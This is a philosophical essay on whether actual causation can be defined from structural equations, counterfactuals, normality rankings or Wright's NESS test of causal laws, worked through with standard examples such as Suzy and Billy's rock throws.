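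None of these definitions contains the word "cause", but whether an equation is correct depends heavily on the rule for choosing the closest worlds. Without that rule, we could make almost any equation correct. Gallow's height would determine the size of the Earth, for instance, if we considered only worlds where the Earth's diameter is a fixed multiple of his height. Gallow lets readers take the rule from whichever theory of counterfactuals they prefer. Tim Maudlin's rule, for example, is to alter the state of the world at a given time and use the fundamental laws to work out what happens afterwards. This rule uses laws and the direction of time, but not causes. If the rule needs causal terms after all, Gallow's account is no more reductive than Woodward's.

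His proof of modularity also assumes that, for any variables and any values, there is a hypothetical intervention that produces those values. Cartwright would deny this for her sealed device. Gallow accepts that, if not even a miracle could set a variable separately, striking out its equation would be the wrong way to represent an intervention. He also describes a case with steam vents where an intervention is possible but striking out the equation gives the wrong result. A switch sends steam to the left or the right, and a lid on the right-hand vent is hot when the steam goes right. When it does, we can cool the lid by swinging it to the left-hand vent. The lid's temperature then still depends on the switch, but in the opposite way, and replacing its equation with a constant would miss this dependence.

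Gallow's account better handles the case where you declined to bet on a random coin that landed heads. Under Maudlin's rule, the coin lands tails in some of the worlds where you bet, so we can't conclude from the rule alone that you would have won. Gallow uses the rule only to find the correct equation. Let B be 1 if you bet, H be 1 if the coin lands heads, and W be 0 if no money changes hands, 1 if you lose and 2 if you win. Then W = B + B × H holds in all the relevant worlds, whether the coin lands heads or tails. Betting doesn't determine how the coin lands, so we keep the actual result, H = 1, and set B to 1. The equation then gives W = 2, which means you would have won.

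This weakens the argument that only causal facts can determine what to hold fixed in a counterfactual. A rule about laws and time determines the equation, and the equation determines that we keep the coin's result. The rule explains the equations, which in turn explain the counterfactuals, so Pearl could be right that equations come before counterfactuals even if causation reduces to something else. A reductionist would still have to explain why we run the laws forward in time rather than backward when we evaluate a supposition.

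## Actual causes defined from equations

Suzy's throw, not Billy's, caused the bottle to shatter. This fact is not contained in any of the equations for the bottle or in the values of the variables. Several philosophers and computer scientists have tried to define actual causation from the equations and values together.

### Why simple dependence fails

The obvious definition is the lawyers' "but-for" test, on which one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. The equations for the bottle are SH = ST, BH = BT and not SH, and BS = SH or BH. If we set ST to 0, then SH is 0, BH is 1 and BS is still 1. The bottle would have shattered even without Suzy's throw, so by this test her throw wasn't a cause.

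Lewis knew that a cause can fail the but-for test, and in 1973 he proposed that *c* causes *e* whenever a chain of dependences leads from *c* to *e*. This gives the right answer for the trainee assassin. Without his shot there would have been no bullet, and without the bullet in flight the victim would have lived, because by then the supervisor had held her fire. But no such chain connects Suzy's throw to the shattering. Her hit depends on her throw, but the shattering doesn't depend on her hit, because Billy's rock was still on its way and would have broken the bottle instead.

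In 2000 Lewis tried to solve this by considering when and how the bottle shattered, as well as whether it did. If Suzy had thrown slightly earlier, the bottle would have shattered slightly earlier, whereas small changes to Billy's throw would have made no difference. Halpern and Pearl reply with a later effect. Suppose that Joe can't drink his chocolate cocktail from the bottle on Tuesday night because it is broken. Suzy's throw caused this too, although Joe would have missed his drink at the same time and in the same way if Billy alone had thrown.

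Chains of dependence can also make Lewis's definition count an event as a cause when it isn't one. In an example that Hitchcock takes from Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. He wouldn't have ducked if the boulder hadn't fallen, and he wouldn't have survived if he hadn't ducked. The definition therefore implies that the boulder's fall caused the hiker to survive.

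### Active routes

Hitchcock's solution is to examine one path of influence at a time. A *route* from X to Z is a sequence of variables in which each is a parent of the next. To test a route, we hold the variables between X and Z on other routes at their actual values. If Z then depends on X, the route is *active*. One event causes another if an active route connects their variables in an appropriate model.

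Two routes lead from Suzy's throw to the shattering. One goes through SH alone, and the other through SH and then BH. To test the shorter route, we hold BH at its actual value, 0, and set ST to 0. SH and BS are then both 0, so the route is active and Suzy's throw is a cause. Given that Billy's rock didn't hit, the bottle would have stayed whole if Suzy hadn't thrown.

Billy's throw has only one route to the shattering, through BH. His throw has no influence on Suzy's hit, so we have nothing to hold fixed. When we set BT to 0, Suzy's rock still hits and the bottle still breaks, so the route is inactive and Billy's throw is not a cause.

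The definition also gives the right result for the boulder. Let F be the boulder's fall, D the hiker's ducking and S his survival, with D = F and S = (not F) or D. If we set F to 0, he survives whether or not we hold D at 1, so neither route is active. But we could add a variable C for the boulder's presence a metre from his head, when it is too late to duck, so that the equations become C = F, D = F and S = (not C) or D. If we hold C at 1 and set F to 0, the hiker doesn't duck and the boulder kills him. The route through ducking is therefore active in this model, and the boulder's fall counts as a cause of his survival.

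Hitchcock rejects this model as inappropriate because using it requires us to take seriously the possibility that a boulder turns up beside someone's head without having fallen. He sets three requirements for an appropriate model. It must not imply false counterfactuals, and it must not represent one event as causing another when the two aren't distinct, as when somebody pushes a button with the left hand instead of the right. It should also leave out possibilities that we consider too remote. He describes this last requirement as pragmatic, so his definition depends partly on what we are willing to take seriously.

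### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Suppose instead that the two rocks hit at the same moment. A simple model has the single equation BS = ST or BT, with both throws set to 1. Philosophers call this *symmetric overdetermination*, and most people count both throws as causes. Yet neither throw has an active route to the shattering, because the bottle still breaks if we stop only one child.

Halpern and Pearl therefore let us give other variables values that they did not actually have, within limits. In the version of their definition from 2005, X = x is an actual cause of Y = y if it meets three conditions:

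1. X = x and Y = y are both actual.
2. We can choose a set W of other variables, and values for them, such that
   - (a) with W at the chosen values, some other value of X would change Y; and
   - (b) with X at its actual value, Y keeps its actual value even if we give any of the variables in W their chosen values and return any of the remaining variables to their actual ones.
3. X = x contains nothing superfluous, so that throwing *and sneezing* is not a cause when throwing is enough.

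When the rocks hit the bottle together, we can suppose that Billy doesn't throw. The shattering then depends on Suzy's throw, as (a) requires, and the bottle still breaks if she throws, as (b) requires. The same reasoning applies to Billy's throw, so both throws are causes.

When Suzy's rock arrives first, we need the model with the hits in it. The table gives the interventions that decide the two verdicts.

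| What we set | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ST = 0 and BH = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BT = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| BT = 0 and SH = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BT = 1, SH = 0 and BH = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we hold BH at 0, the shattering depends on Suzy's throw. Condition (b) holds automatically, since 0 is BH's actual value. Stopping Billy's throw makes no difference unless we also make Suzy's rock miss. But if Suzy's rock misses while Billy throws, and we return BH to its actual value of 0, the bottle stays whole, which violates (b). Stopping Suzy's throw instead of her hit violates (b) in the same way, and no other choice works, so Billy's throw is not a cause.

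Halpern later simplified the definition by dropping (b) and requiring that variables be held fixed only at their actual values. Halpern and Pass use this version in *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025). It gives the same results when Suzy's rock arrives first. When the rocks hit at the same time, neither throw counts as a cause by itself, but the two throws together do.

### Laws, facts and a choice of variables

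These definitions would not be reductive if we had to know who broke the bottle before writing the equations. Halpern and Pearl consider a model in which BS has three values: intact, shattered as a result of Suzy's rock, and shattered as a result of Billy's. This gives the right answer, but they admit that it "borders on cheating", because "as a result of" already identifies the actual cause. A critic could make a similar complaint about the equation BH = BT and not SH, since the broken bottle, not Suzy's hit, leaves Billy's rock with nothing to strike.

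They answer with a model that divides the story into moments. In a shortened version, Suzy's rock arrives at the first moment and Billy's at the second. H₁ and H₂ say whether a rock hits the bottle at each moment, and B₁ and B₂ say whether the bottle is broken:

- H₁ = ST
- B₁ = H₁
- H₂ = BT and not B₁
- B₂ = B₁ or H₂

The same two rules apply at both moments. A rock hits if someone has thrown it and the bottle isn't already broken, and the bottle is broken if it was broken before or a rock hits it now. Anyone who knows about rocks and glass could write these rules without knowing who threw first. The definition still counts Suzy's throw as a cause, because if we hold H₂ at 0 and stop her throw, the bottle survives. Billy's throw makes a difference only if we set B₁ to 0, and then returning H₂ to 0 leaves the bottle whole, which violates (b).

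So the definition derives actual causes from type-level causal laws and the facts about who threw when, whether or not those laws are primitive. Rival accounts with the same aim include Richard Wright's NESS test, under which a condition is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the effect.

In *Pearl on Actual Causation*, Hitchcock (2021) describes actual causation as an "overlay" on more basic causal structure. We can predict what would happen to the bottle under any intervention without deciding who broke it. He concludes that actual causation, perhaps like justice, might be partly subjective and impossible to define precisely, even if causal structure is objective. He also thinks that neither Pearl's definitions nor any later one matches all our judgments. If he is right about the overlay, these failures do little to weaken the theory of causal laws.

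The reduction also needs a third ingredient, the modeller's choice of variables. Suppose that Billy falls ill and his doctor forgets to treat him. In a model with one variable for the treatment, the doctor's omission is a cause of Billy's still being ill the next day. But the hospital has 99 other doctors who could have treated him, and if we add a variable for each, their omissions become causes too. Halpern and Pearl regard this relativity as an advantage, because it focuses the argument on which model is better. It is a problem for a reductionist, because the laws and the facts are the same whichever variables we choose. They therefore don't fix the actual causes until we have either a rule for choosing variables or a reason to accept that "cause" is relative to a model.

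### A fire and a poisoned drink

Even after we choose the variables, the equations and values may not be enough to identify the actual causes. *Structural Equations and Beyond* (Huber 2014) discusses two stories from a 2010 paper by Halpern and Hitchcock. In one, lightning strikes a forest just as an arsonist drops a lit match, and either would have been enough to start the fire. In the other, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a drink, but the assassin has decided not to poison it, and the intended victim survives.

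| | Forest fire | Drink |
|---|---|---|
| First variable | L = 1: lightning strikes | A = 1: the assassin adds *no* poison |
| Second variable | M = 1: the arsonist drops a match | B = 1: the bodyguard adds the antidote |
| Outcome | F = 1: the forest burns | S = 1: the victim survives |
| Equation | F = L or M | S = A or B |

The models are isomorphic, meaning that renaming the variables turns one into the other. Yet people call the match a cause of the fire and don't call the antidote a cause of the survival. The second story is a case of *bogus prevention*, because the antidote had nothing to prevent.

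A definition that uses only the equations and the actual values must treat the match and the antidote alike. Under the 2005 definition, both are causes, because the fire depends on the match if we suppose there was no lightning, and survival depends on the antidote if we suppose the drink was poisoned. Under the active-route definition, neither is a cause, which is right for the antidote but wrong for the match. Under Halpern's simplified definition, the match and the lightning together form a cause, as do the antidote and the absence of poison.

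One explanation of the difference is that the imagined situations aren't equally normal. A forest with no lightning and no arsonist is ordinary, but a drink with poison and no antidote is unusual and alarming, so we are reluctant to judge the actual drink by comparison with it. Another explanation is that the match actually set trees alight, whereas the antidote had no poison to neutralize and did nothing. These explanations lead to different repairs of the definition.

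### Adding normality

Hall, Hitchcock, Menzies and Halpern have proposed versions of the first repair, which adds information about which values are normal, or *default*. Halpern and Hitchcock give every possible situation a rank, with 0 for the most normal. They allow tests for dependence only in situations at least as normal as the actual one.

Huber found that their own ranking doesn't deliver the verdict they wanted:

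| Situation | Rank |
|---|---|
| No poison, no antidote, victim survives | 0 |
| No poison, antidote, victim survives (actual) | 1 |
| Poison, no antidote, victim dies (test) | 1 |

The test situation is exactly as normal as the actual one, so the rule allows it, and the antidote is still a cause. Huber corrects this by comparing the test situation with the most normal situation in which the variables in W have their actual values. Here W contains only the poison variable. The most normal situation without poison has rank 0, so the test situation is too abnormal to use, and the antidote is no longer a cause. The match passes Huber's test, because a forest with neither lightning nor a match has rank 0.

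This repair adds standards of normality to the laws and facts that actual causation reduces to. A reductionist can accept the addition if "normal" means "frequent" or "permitted", neither of which obviously presupposes causation. But Halpern and Hitchcock concede that the addition makes causal judgments "subjective" in a second way, since they already depend on the choice of variables.

A more serious difficulty arises if we set the story in a court where assassins poison most drinks and bodyguards usually forget the antidote. Poison without antidote is then the normal situation, with rank 0, so both versions of the rule let us test for dependence in that situation. If one evening the bodyguard remembers the antidote and the assassin forgets the poison, the antidote therefore counts as a cause of the victim's survival. That seems wrong because the antidote had no poison to act on, even though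 poisoning is common at this court.

### Choosing a better model

Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer reject defaults in their 2017 paper "Cause without Default" and instead attribute the problem to the use of an unsuitable model.

A better model could help with the drink. Let P be 1 if the drink contains poison, and let N be 1 if the antidote neutralizes poison, so that N = P and B, and S = (not P) or N. In the actual situation P is 0, B is 1, N is 0 and S is 1. Survival depends on the antidote only if we set P to 1. But with both poison and antidote in the drink, returning N to its actual value of 0 kills the victim, which violates (b). So the antidote isn't a cause, for the same reason that Billy's throw wasn't. The absence of poison is a cause, since adding poison while holding N at 0 would have killed the victim. These verdicts don't depend on how often people poison drinks.

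If we add variables for the trees that the lightning and the match each set alight, the match remains a cause of the fire. The two stories then have different equations, so we can explain the different judgments without appealing to normality.

However, we need a reason to prefer the larger model other than that it gives the answer we wanted. The reason can't simply be that it has more detail. Adding a variable corrected the verdict about the antidote, but adding one to the story of the hiker made the falling boulder count as a cause of his survival. Halpern and Pearl deal with cases like the hiker's by letting the modeller rule out certain combinations of values, such as a boulder near his head that never fell. But the modeller then has to decide which ones to rule out.

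Requiring a suitable model to capture the *essential causal structure* of the situation can be circular, depending on the theory's aim. Halpern and Pearl take type-level causal laws for granted, so they can cite the law that antidotes work by neutralizing poison as a reason to include N. Their reasoning would be circular only if "essential" meant "needed to identify the actual cause". But in a theory meant to reduce causation as a whole, the requirement is circular whatever "essential" means, because it uses causal structure to select the models that were supposed to explain causation. Such a theory needs a test of suitability in other terms. Hitchcock's requirement that a model imply no false counterfactuals might qualify, given a non-causal account of counterfactuals, but it isn't strict enough, because the small model of the drink meets it and still gives the wrong verdict under the 2005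 definition.

### One ordering for laws and normality

Huber agrees that equations are not enough, but he doesn't think we need to add normality separately. Structural equations and normality can both come from a single ranking of possible worlds. He interprets a world's rank as its *counterfactual distance*. As with similarity in Lewis's theory, the closest worlds determine which counterfactuals are true.

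To match a causal model, the ranking has to meet two constraints. The first is that worlds that violate more of the equations rank as more distant, with violations early in the causal order counting for more than later ones. This constraint alone would allow backtracking. Suppose that lightning has struck and started a fire, and that the only equation is F = L. A world with lightning and no fire violates the equation, but a world with neither does not, so the ranking would imply that without the fire there would have been no lightning. Huber therefore adds a second constraint, which takes priority over the first, that worlds that keep the actual values of the exogenous variables are closer than worlds that change them. The closest world without the fire is then one where the lightning still strikes.

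He proves that for any acyclic model with a ranking that meets these constraints, a ranking of worlds alone can make the same counterfactuals true. Each equation corresponds to a set of counterfactuals that hold in every world of the model, so he thinks we can still call equations laws. The ranking also covers counterfactuals that causal models normally can't handle, such as those with "or" in the *if*-clause.

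Normality comes from the same ranking before we update it on the actual context. In that earlier ranking, poison in the drink and lightning over the forest are both abnormal. Updating moves worlds with a different context further away, and the updated ranking gives the counterfactuals. The fire and the drink look alike in the updated ranking, but the earlier ranking still distinguishes them. Huber concludes that structural equations are "insufficient and unnecessary for causality".

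The proof supports "unnecessary" only in the sense that another formalism can serve the same purpose. Huber treats counterfactual distance as primitive, so he doesn't explain why one world is closer than another. His constraint on the equations also refers to which variables are upstream of which, and he takes this order from the causal model. To explain causation by the ranking, one would have to describe the right ranking without first consulting the equations. Huber keeps Halpern and Hitchcock's use of normality in the definition of actual causation, so the court where poisoning is routine is a problem for him too.

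### Causation without structural equations

Halpern and Pass also dispense with equations, but they start from the definition of actual causation. They keep what they regard as its central idea and state it for any framework that contains counterfactuals. A is a cause of B if:

1. A and B are both true.
2. There is a true condition C such that, if A had been false and C had still been true, B would have been false.
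3. No weaker statement than A would do in its place.

For Suzy's throw, C is "Billy's rock does not hit the bottle". If she hadn't thrown and his rock had still not hit, the bottle wouldn't have shattered. We can now apply the same reasoning directly to Lewis's possible worlds. A and B can also be more complicated than the values of variables, and can include "or", people's beliefs, or further counterfactuals.

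The definition needs a restriction on C. Otherwise, if a passer-by sneezed, we could let C be the true statement "a passer-by sneezed or the bottle did not shatter". If we then suppose that nobody sneezed and C still holds, logic alone implies that the bottle did not shatter. By the same reasoning, every true statement would be a cause of the shattering. If C can only be a list of actual values of variables, the definition agrees exactly with Halpern's simplified definition in causal models. In possible-worlds structures that closely match an acyclic causal model, the two definitions agree if C can also contain a limited kind of "or".

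The limited "or" matters when there are many alternatives to an action. Bob is in a room with a bomb that he could defuse by entering a 100-digit code. He runs away, and it explodes. On the Halpern–Pearl definition, his running away is a cause, because *some* number would have defused the bomb. On the abstract definition without "or", whether his running away is a cause depends on what he would have entered if he had stayed, so it is a cause if he knew the code and not if he didn't. Halpern and Pass find the abstract definition's answer more reasonable for a 100-digit code, though perhaps not for a one-digit code. They are still exploring whether restricting C to normal alternatives would capture the difference.

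Their results support Hall's charge that causal models add nothing to counterfactuals, at least for *stating* a definition of actual causation. The definition can do without equations, but it needs the right counterfactuals. Suppose the closest world in which Billy doesn't throw is one in which neither child does, perhaps because both would have stayed at home. Then the bottle wouldn't have shattered if Billy hadn't thrown, and his throw counts as a cause of the shattering. Halpern and Pass can restore the usual verdict by including the actual context in C, so that Suzy still throws. A causal model doesn't need this addition, because an intervention on Billy's throw leaves the context unchanged. Without the equations, we need some other basis for holding Suzy's throw fixed when we suppose that Billy doesn't throw.

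## Causal sufficiency and Wright's causal laws

The definitions of actual causation in the previous section all depend on what would have happened without the cause, perhaps with other things held fixed. The American legal scholar Richard Wright instead asks which causal laws were at work. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation: Linguistic, Philosophical, Legal and Economic*, repeat an old complaint that imagining what would have happened takes "the eye off the ball", because we want to know how the effect actually came about. If structural equations can express Wright's laws, they may have causal content that doesn't come from counterfactuals.

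### A necessary element of a sufficient set

Under Wright's NESS (*necessary element of a sufficient set*) test, a condition was a cause if it belonged to a set of actual conditions that were together sufficient for the effect, and the rest of the set was not sufficient. H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed the idea in 1959, and Wright named and revised it in 1985.

Suppose two fires merge and destroy a house. Either fire alone would have destroyed it, so neither was a cause by the but-for test. For the NESS test, we take a set of conditions made up of one fire, the oxygen, the fuel, the wind and the lack of rain. This set is sufficient for the destruction of the house, but it wouldn't be without the fire. The same is true of a set with the other fire in its place, so both fires were causes by the NESS test.

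The test also works for conditions that are too weak to produce the effect without others of the same kind. Suppose three directors vote for a motion that needs two votes. Any two of the votes form a sufficient set, and neither vote in the pair is enough without the other, so all three votes are causes. We leave the third vote out of the set without having to imagine that the third director abstained.

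Wright calls this *weak* necessity and the but-for relation *strong* necessity. Wright and Puppe treat the but-for test as a special case of their own test. The but-for test works when only one sufficient set is complete, because any condition necessary for that set's sufficiency is then also necessary for the effect.

### Lawful and causal sufficiency

An example from Wright and Puppe helps clarify what "sufficient" means here. A victim drinks a lethal dose of poison that has no antidote. By the laws of nature, the victim will be dead within hours. But while the poison is still spreading through the body, somebody cuts off the victim's head with an axe.

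The poison was sufficient for the death in the sense that we can deduce the death from the dose and the laws. Wright calls this *lawful* sufficiency. But the poison didn't cause the death. *Causal* sufficiency requires every condition in the "if" part of a causal law to actually hold, and the law by which poison kills requires the victim to be alive when the poison takes effect. That condition didn't hold, because the victim had already bled to death, but all the conditions for death by bleeding did.

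In *Causation and the Law*, Richard Fumerton and Ken Kress (2001) showed why Wright needs this distinction. They discuss a ship that arrives late because a collapsed bridge blocks the channel. A second bridge further up the river has also collapsed, and it would have stopped the ship if the first had not. Wright had argued that the second collapse was not a cause, because the ship never reached that bridge. But we can deduce the delay from the blocked channel at the second bridge, the ship's position below it and the lack of another route. So if "sufficient" only means lawfully sufficient, the second collapse passes the NESS test.

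In a 2011 article, Wright defines a causal law as a statement, based on experience, that connects a set of general conditions to a distinct consequent. If all the conditions in the set hold, the consequent follows at once, "regardless of the state of any other conditions". It would not follow if any condition in the set were missing. The law is also directional, in that the conditions cause the consequent "but not vice versa".

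Because this definition uses the word "causes", it can seem circular. Fumerton and Kress say that a test for causation that relies on causal laws is "nearly tantamount to defining causation as causation". This criticism is fair if the test is meant to explain what causation in general is, but less so if it is meant to explain *actual* causation by type-level causal laws. The latter is a substantial claim that some people deny. The legal philosopher Michael Moore, for example, thinks we simply recognize causation in the particular case. Wright (2024), in *Moore on Causation and Responsibility*, argues that this view relies too heavily on Moore's own intuitions.

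Wright might still hope to describe the laws without using causal words. Wright and Puppe follow John Stuart Mill, who held that a law of nature is a regularity that has no exceptions under any possible conditions, that we learn it from observation, and that it belongs to the simplest set of regularities from which we can explain everything else. This account doesn't mention causes, and it also helps with the barometer, because the regularity that storms follow falling barometers fails when somebody tampers with the instrument.

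It doesn't provide a direction, though. When the sun is at 45 degrees, we can deduce a flagpole's height from its shadow as easily as the reverse, yet the shadow doesn't determine the height. The order of events in time helps little, since the shadow appears practically at once. So Wright's laws are causal laws, and their direction needs explaining as much as the direction of Pearl's equations does.

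### Equations as causal laws

Wright told Beckers that he is "fundamentally opposed to counterfactual analyses of causation" and sceptical of formal accounts based on structural equations. Pearl has been just as critical of accounts like Wright's. He grants that many researchers share the intuition behind the NESS test, but objects that "the language of logical necessity and sufficiency is inadequate" for expressing it. In *The Actual Cause*, Pearl (2013) uses a version of Wright's two-fire example in which one fire burns the house down before the other arrives. Either fire was sufficient and neither was necessary, so Pearl concludes that we also need information about the process that leads from cause to effect.

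Beckers points out that Wright and Pearl agree about more than they seem to. Both deny that logical sufficiency is enough, and both appeal to something causal to make up the difference. His argument for combining them goes roughly like this:

1. Pearl's equations express laws.
2. Wright's causal laws are the same kind of thing. They are general, and they run in one direction.
3. So we can interpret structural equations as causal laws and write the NESS test in terms of them.

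Premise 1 relies on Pearl's loose use of the word "law" on page 27 of *Causality*. Unlike Wright's laws, an equation for a toaster or a household budget has exceptions. Beckers accepts that an equation only approximates the laws, because it leaves out most of the conditions a full statement would include. Wright thinks the same of the generalizations we use in practice, so this difference doesn't weaken the argument much.

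Why, then, is Wright so opposed to structural equations? Beckers suspects that he is really objecting to other assumptions that usually accompany them. The Halpern–Pearl definition and its many relatives make four:

| Assumption | What it means | Does the NESS test satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Formalism | We can define actual causation with structural equations | Yes, if Beckers is right |
| Dependence | If the effect would not have happened without an event, that event is a cause | Yes |
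| Counterfactual | An event is a cause only if some alternative to it would not have been causally sufficient for the effect | No |
| Interventionism | An event is a cause exactly when the effect depends on it under some suitable intervention | No |

Wright must reject Counterfactual and Interventionism. Beckers finds nothing in Wright's work against Dependence, and Wright and Puppe seem to support it when they treat the but-for test as a special case. Wright can accept Formalism while rejecting Counterfactual and Interventionism, provided that somebody can write the NESS test in equations.

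### Suzy's throw without a counterfactual test

Beckers does this in three steps, starting with *sufficiency*. In a given context, an assignment of values to some variables is sufficient for E = e if the equation for E gives the value e whatever values the other endogenous variables take.

Next, C = c is a *direct NESS-cause* of E = e if we can find a set of variables W, with values w, such that:

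- C = c and W = w are both actual;
- together they are sufficient for E = e; and
- W = w is not sufficient for E = e without C = c.

Finally, C = c is a *NESS-cause* of E = e if a chain of direct NESS-causes leads from one to the other.

When A and B are both 1 in the equation E = A or B, A = 1 guarantees that E = 1 whatever the value of B, whereas the empty set of conditions does not. So A = 1 is a direct NESS-cause of E = 1, with W empty, and so is B = 1. Beckers reads the equation as stating "precisely two causal laws" that can produce E = 1, one for each variable. When A and B are both 0, both values are needed to guarantee that E = 0. Each is therefore a necessary element of the same sufficient set, so both are causes again.

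In the earlier example, Suzy and Billy both throw. Suzy's throw is sufficient for her rock to hit, by the equation SH = ST, and her hit is sufficient for the bottle to shatter, by the equation BS = SH or BH. These links form a chain, so her throw is a NESS-cause of the shattering.

No such chain runs from Billy's throw to the shattering. The equation for the shattering doesn't mention his throw, so it could affect the bottle only through BH, and BH is 0. Suzy's hit is sufficient for BH = 0 by the equation BH = BT and not SH, so Billy's throw adds nothing to the sufficient set. The chain of equations describes the process, so it also meets Pearl's demand for information about the process. We didn't have to work out whether the bottle would have shattered if Suzy hadn't thrown.

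Writing the test in equations also avoids a problem that Fumerton and Kress noticed. If any true statement can belong to a sufficient set, a man's blue shirt can count as a cause of the fire in his basement, through much the same use of "or" that Halpern and Pass had to exclude. Beckers's sets contain only the values of variables, which rules out such "or" statements.

In some cases the NESS test also does better than a counterfactual definition. Beckers gives an abstract example that we can turn into a story. A lamp can get its power from the mains or from a generator, which starts when the mains fails. Let D be 1 if the mains is working, C be 1 if the cable to the mains is plugged in, G be 1 if the generator is running, and E be 1 if the lamp is lit:

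- G = not D
- E = (C and D) or G

The mains has failed, and a generator is powering a lamp whose mains cable is still plugged in. On the 2005 Halpern–Pearl definition, the plugged-in cable is a cause of the light, because the lamp would depend on the cable if the mains were working. On the NESS test it is not a cause, because a cable to a dead supply doesn't complete any sufficient set. The NESS test is surely right about this.

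### The Counterfactual NESS definition

The NESS test also goes wrong when Suzy doesn't throw and Billy does. Her not throwing is sufficient for SH = 0. SH = 0 and Billy's throw are together sufficient for Billy's hit, while his throw alone is not. His hit is sufficient for the shattering. Because of this chain, the test counts Suzy's *not* throwing as a cause of the shattering, which Beckers considers unacceptable.

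The example of the boulder and the hiker raises a similar problem. The boulder's fall (F) is sufficient for the hiker's ducking (D) by the equation D = F, and his ducking is sufficient for his survival (S) by the equation S = (not F) or D. The fall is therefore a NESS-cause of his survival, even though he would also have survived if the boulder hadn't fallen, since that too is sufficient for survival. Beckers uses equations of this form to prove that the NESS test violates both Counterfactual and Interventionism.

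Beckers therefore adds a counterfactual condition. Call the variables between a cause and its effect the *path* of the chain, so that a direct cause has an empty path. On his *Counterfactual NESS* definition, C = c causes E = e if

- C = c is a NESS-cause of E = e along some path p; and
- for some other value c′, if C had been c′, then C = c′ would not have been a NESS-cause of E = e along p or along any path that uses only variables from p.

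The idea is that a cause has to make a difference, at least to *how* the effect comes about.

| Candidate cause | Its path | What the alternative would do | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy throws, and so does Billy | SH | Not throwing would cause the shattering through SH and BH | Cause, since BH is not on the original path |
| Suzy doesn't throw, but Billy does | SH, BH | Throwing would cause the shattering through SH | Not a cause |
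| The boulder falls | D | Not falling would cause the survival directly | Not a cause |

These verdicts are all plausible. But Beckers presents the definition as a compromise between the two traditions, and it satisfies Counterfactual, which Wright rejects. So the plain NESS test provides the clearest case for doing without counterfactuals, though its verdicts are less attractive.

### Eight interventions in one claim of sufficiency

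Beckers himself proves a result that seems to undermine even this case (Proposition 1). A set of values is sufficient for E = e exactly when E = e holds under every intervention that sets those values, whatever values it gives the remaining endogenous variables (apart from E).

For example, "Suzy's hit is sufficient for the shattering" is equivalent to eight claims about interventions. In each, we set SH to 1, choose values for ST, BT and BH, and find that the bottle shatters. Only the value of BH could have made a difference, so the eight claims come down to two:

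- If we made Suzy's rock hit and Billy's rock miss, the bottle would shatter.
- If we made both rocks hit, the bottle would shatter.

Both are conditionals about what would happen, and in this model the situation in the lower one arises only under an intervention. Someone who hoped to avoid counterfactuals altogether might well be dissatisfied.

Beckers declines to discuss what counts as a counterfactual, which he calls a "notoriously overloaded" concept, and prefers to compare equations and causal laws side by side. But his argument could be defending either of two theses:

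- *No counterfactual test.* We can find out whether C caused E on a particular occasion without asking what would have happened on that occasion if C had been absent.
- *No counterfactual content.* The causal laws that we use to find this out do not imply anything about what would happen in situations that never arise.

The argument supports the thesis that actual causation needs no counterfactual test. The cause's absence enters the NESS test only through the requirement that W = w not be sufficient without C = c. That is, for *some* values of the remaining variables, C would have a different value and E would not be e. But those values need not be the ones that would have resulted from C's absence on that occasion. The boulder's fall can therefore be a NESS-cause of the hiker's survival even though he would have survived without it.

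The argument does not support the thesis that causal laws have no counterfactual content. Proposition 1 contradicts that thesis for structural equations, and Wright's definition contradicts it for causal laws. Wright requires that the consequent follow regardless of all other conditions, which means it would follow even in conditions that never occur. He also requires that it would not follow if some of the antecedent conditions were missing.

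Wright doesn't need that thesis, because he and Puppe understand the relation between laws and counterfactuals differently. They argue that the only rational way to find out what would have happened is to apply general laws to the imagined case. Even Lewis, they say, must assume that causal laws govern his possible worlds. On their view, laws imply counterfactuals because they explain them. Proposition 1 can't refute this, because it only states an equivalence. Pearl agrees with Wright that laws are prior to counterfactuals.

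Another of Beckers's theorems fits their view. An effect depends counterfactually on C = c exactly when C = c is a NESS-cause of the actual effect and some other value of C would have been a NESS-cause of a different effect. So we can define counterfactual dependence by applying the NESS test twice, once to the actual situation and once to one where C has that other value.

The translation also works in the other direction. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, distinguishes six kinds of causal sufficiency and combines each with two readings of "necessary". One of the twelve resulting definitions of actual causation is equivalent to Halpern's simplified definition, which is openly counterfactual. We therefore can't infer much about what a definition is ultimately based on from whether it uses the word "sufficient" or the word "would".

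Proposition 1 also implies that if we know the value E takes under every intervention that sets all the other variables, in every context, we know the whole function on the right-hand side of E's equation. Mathematically, the equation contains nothing else. So if Wright's causal laws contain anything beyond the results of these interventions, a single equation can't express it.

### One function, several laws

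Consider two ways to write an equation for E:

| A | B | A or B | A or (B and not A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two formulas give the same value in every row, so they express the same function. But they suggest different laws. "A or B" suggests that A and B each produce E. "A or (B and not A)" suggests that A produces E, and that B does so only when A is absent.

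Let A be the arrival of a fire from the north, B the arrival of a fire from the south, and E the house's being in ruins by nightfall. Suppose first that the fires arrive together whenever both come. Each can then burn the house whether or not the other is there, so when both come, both are causes. Now suppose that a fire from the north would arrive at noon and a fire from the south at four o'clock. The southern fire can burn the house only if no fire came from the north, because otherwise there is no house left to burn. So when both come, only the northern fire is a cause. E is the same function of A and B in both cases, but Wright and Puppe think the difference between the cases is essential to any account of causation.

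Beckers's definition depends only on the function. In a model with just these three variables, it counts both fires as causes even when one arrives four hours late. He can't solve this by appealing to how the equation is written, because he criticizes an earlier version of the NESS test, by Richard Baldwin and Eric Neufeld, for depending on that. On their definition, when A and B are both 0, neither value is a cause of E = 0 if the equation is written as "E = A and B", but both are if it is written as "not E = not A or not B". Beckers is right that a change of notation shouldn't change what caused what. But then the function A or B doesn't express "precisely two causal laws", because we can't tell from the function which laws underlie it.

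Wright requires that causal laws contain no superfluous conditions, but this rule selects the wrong law for the fire that arrives at four. B = 1 guarantees E = 1 without the condition "not A", so the rule selects "if B, then E".

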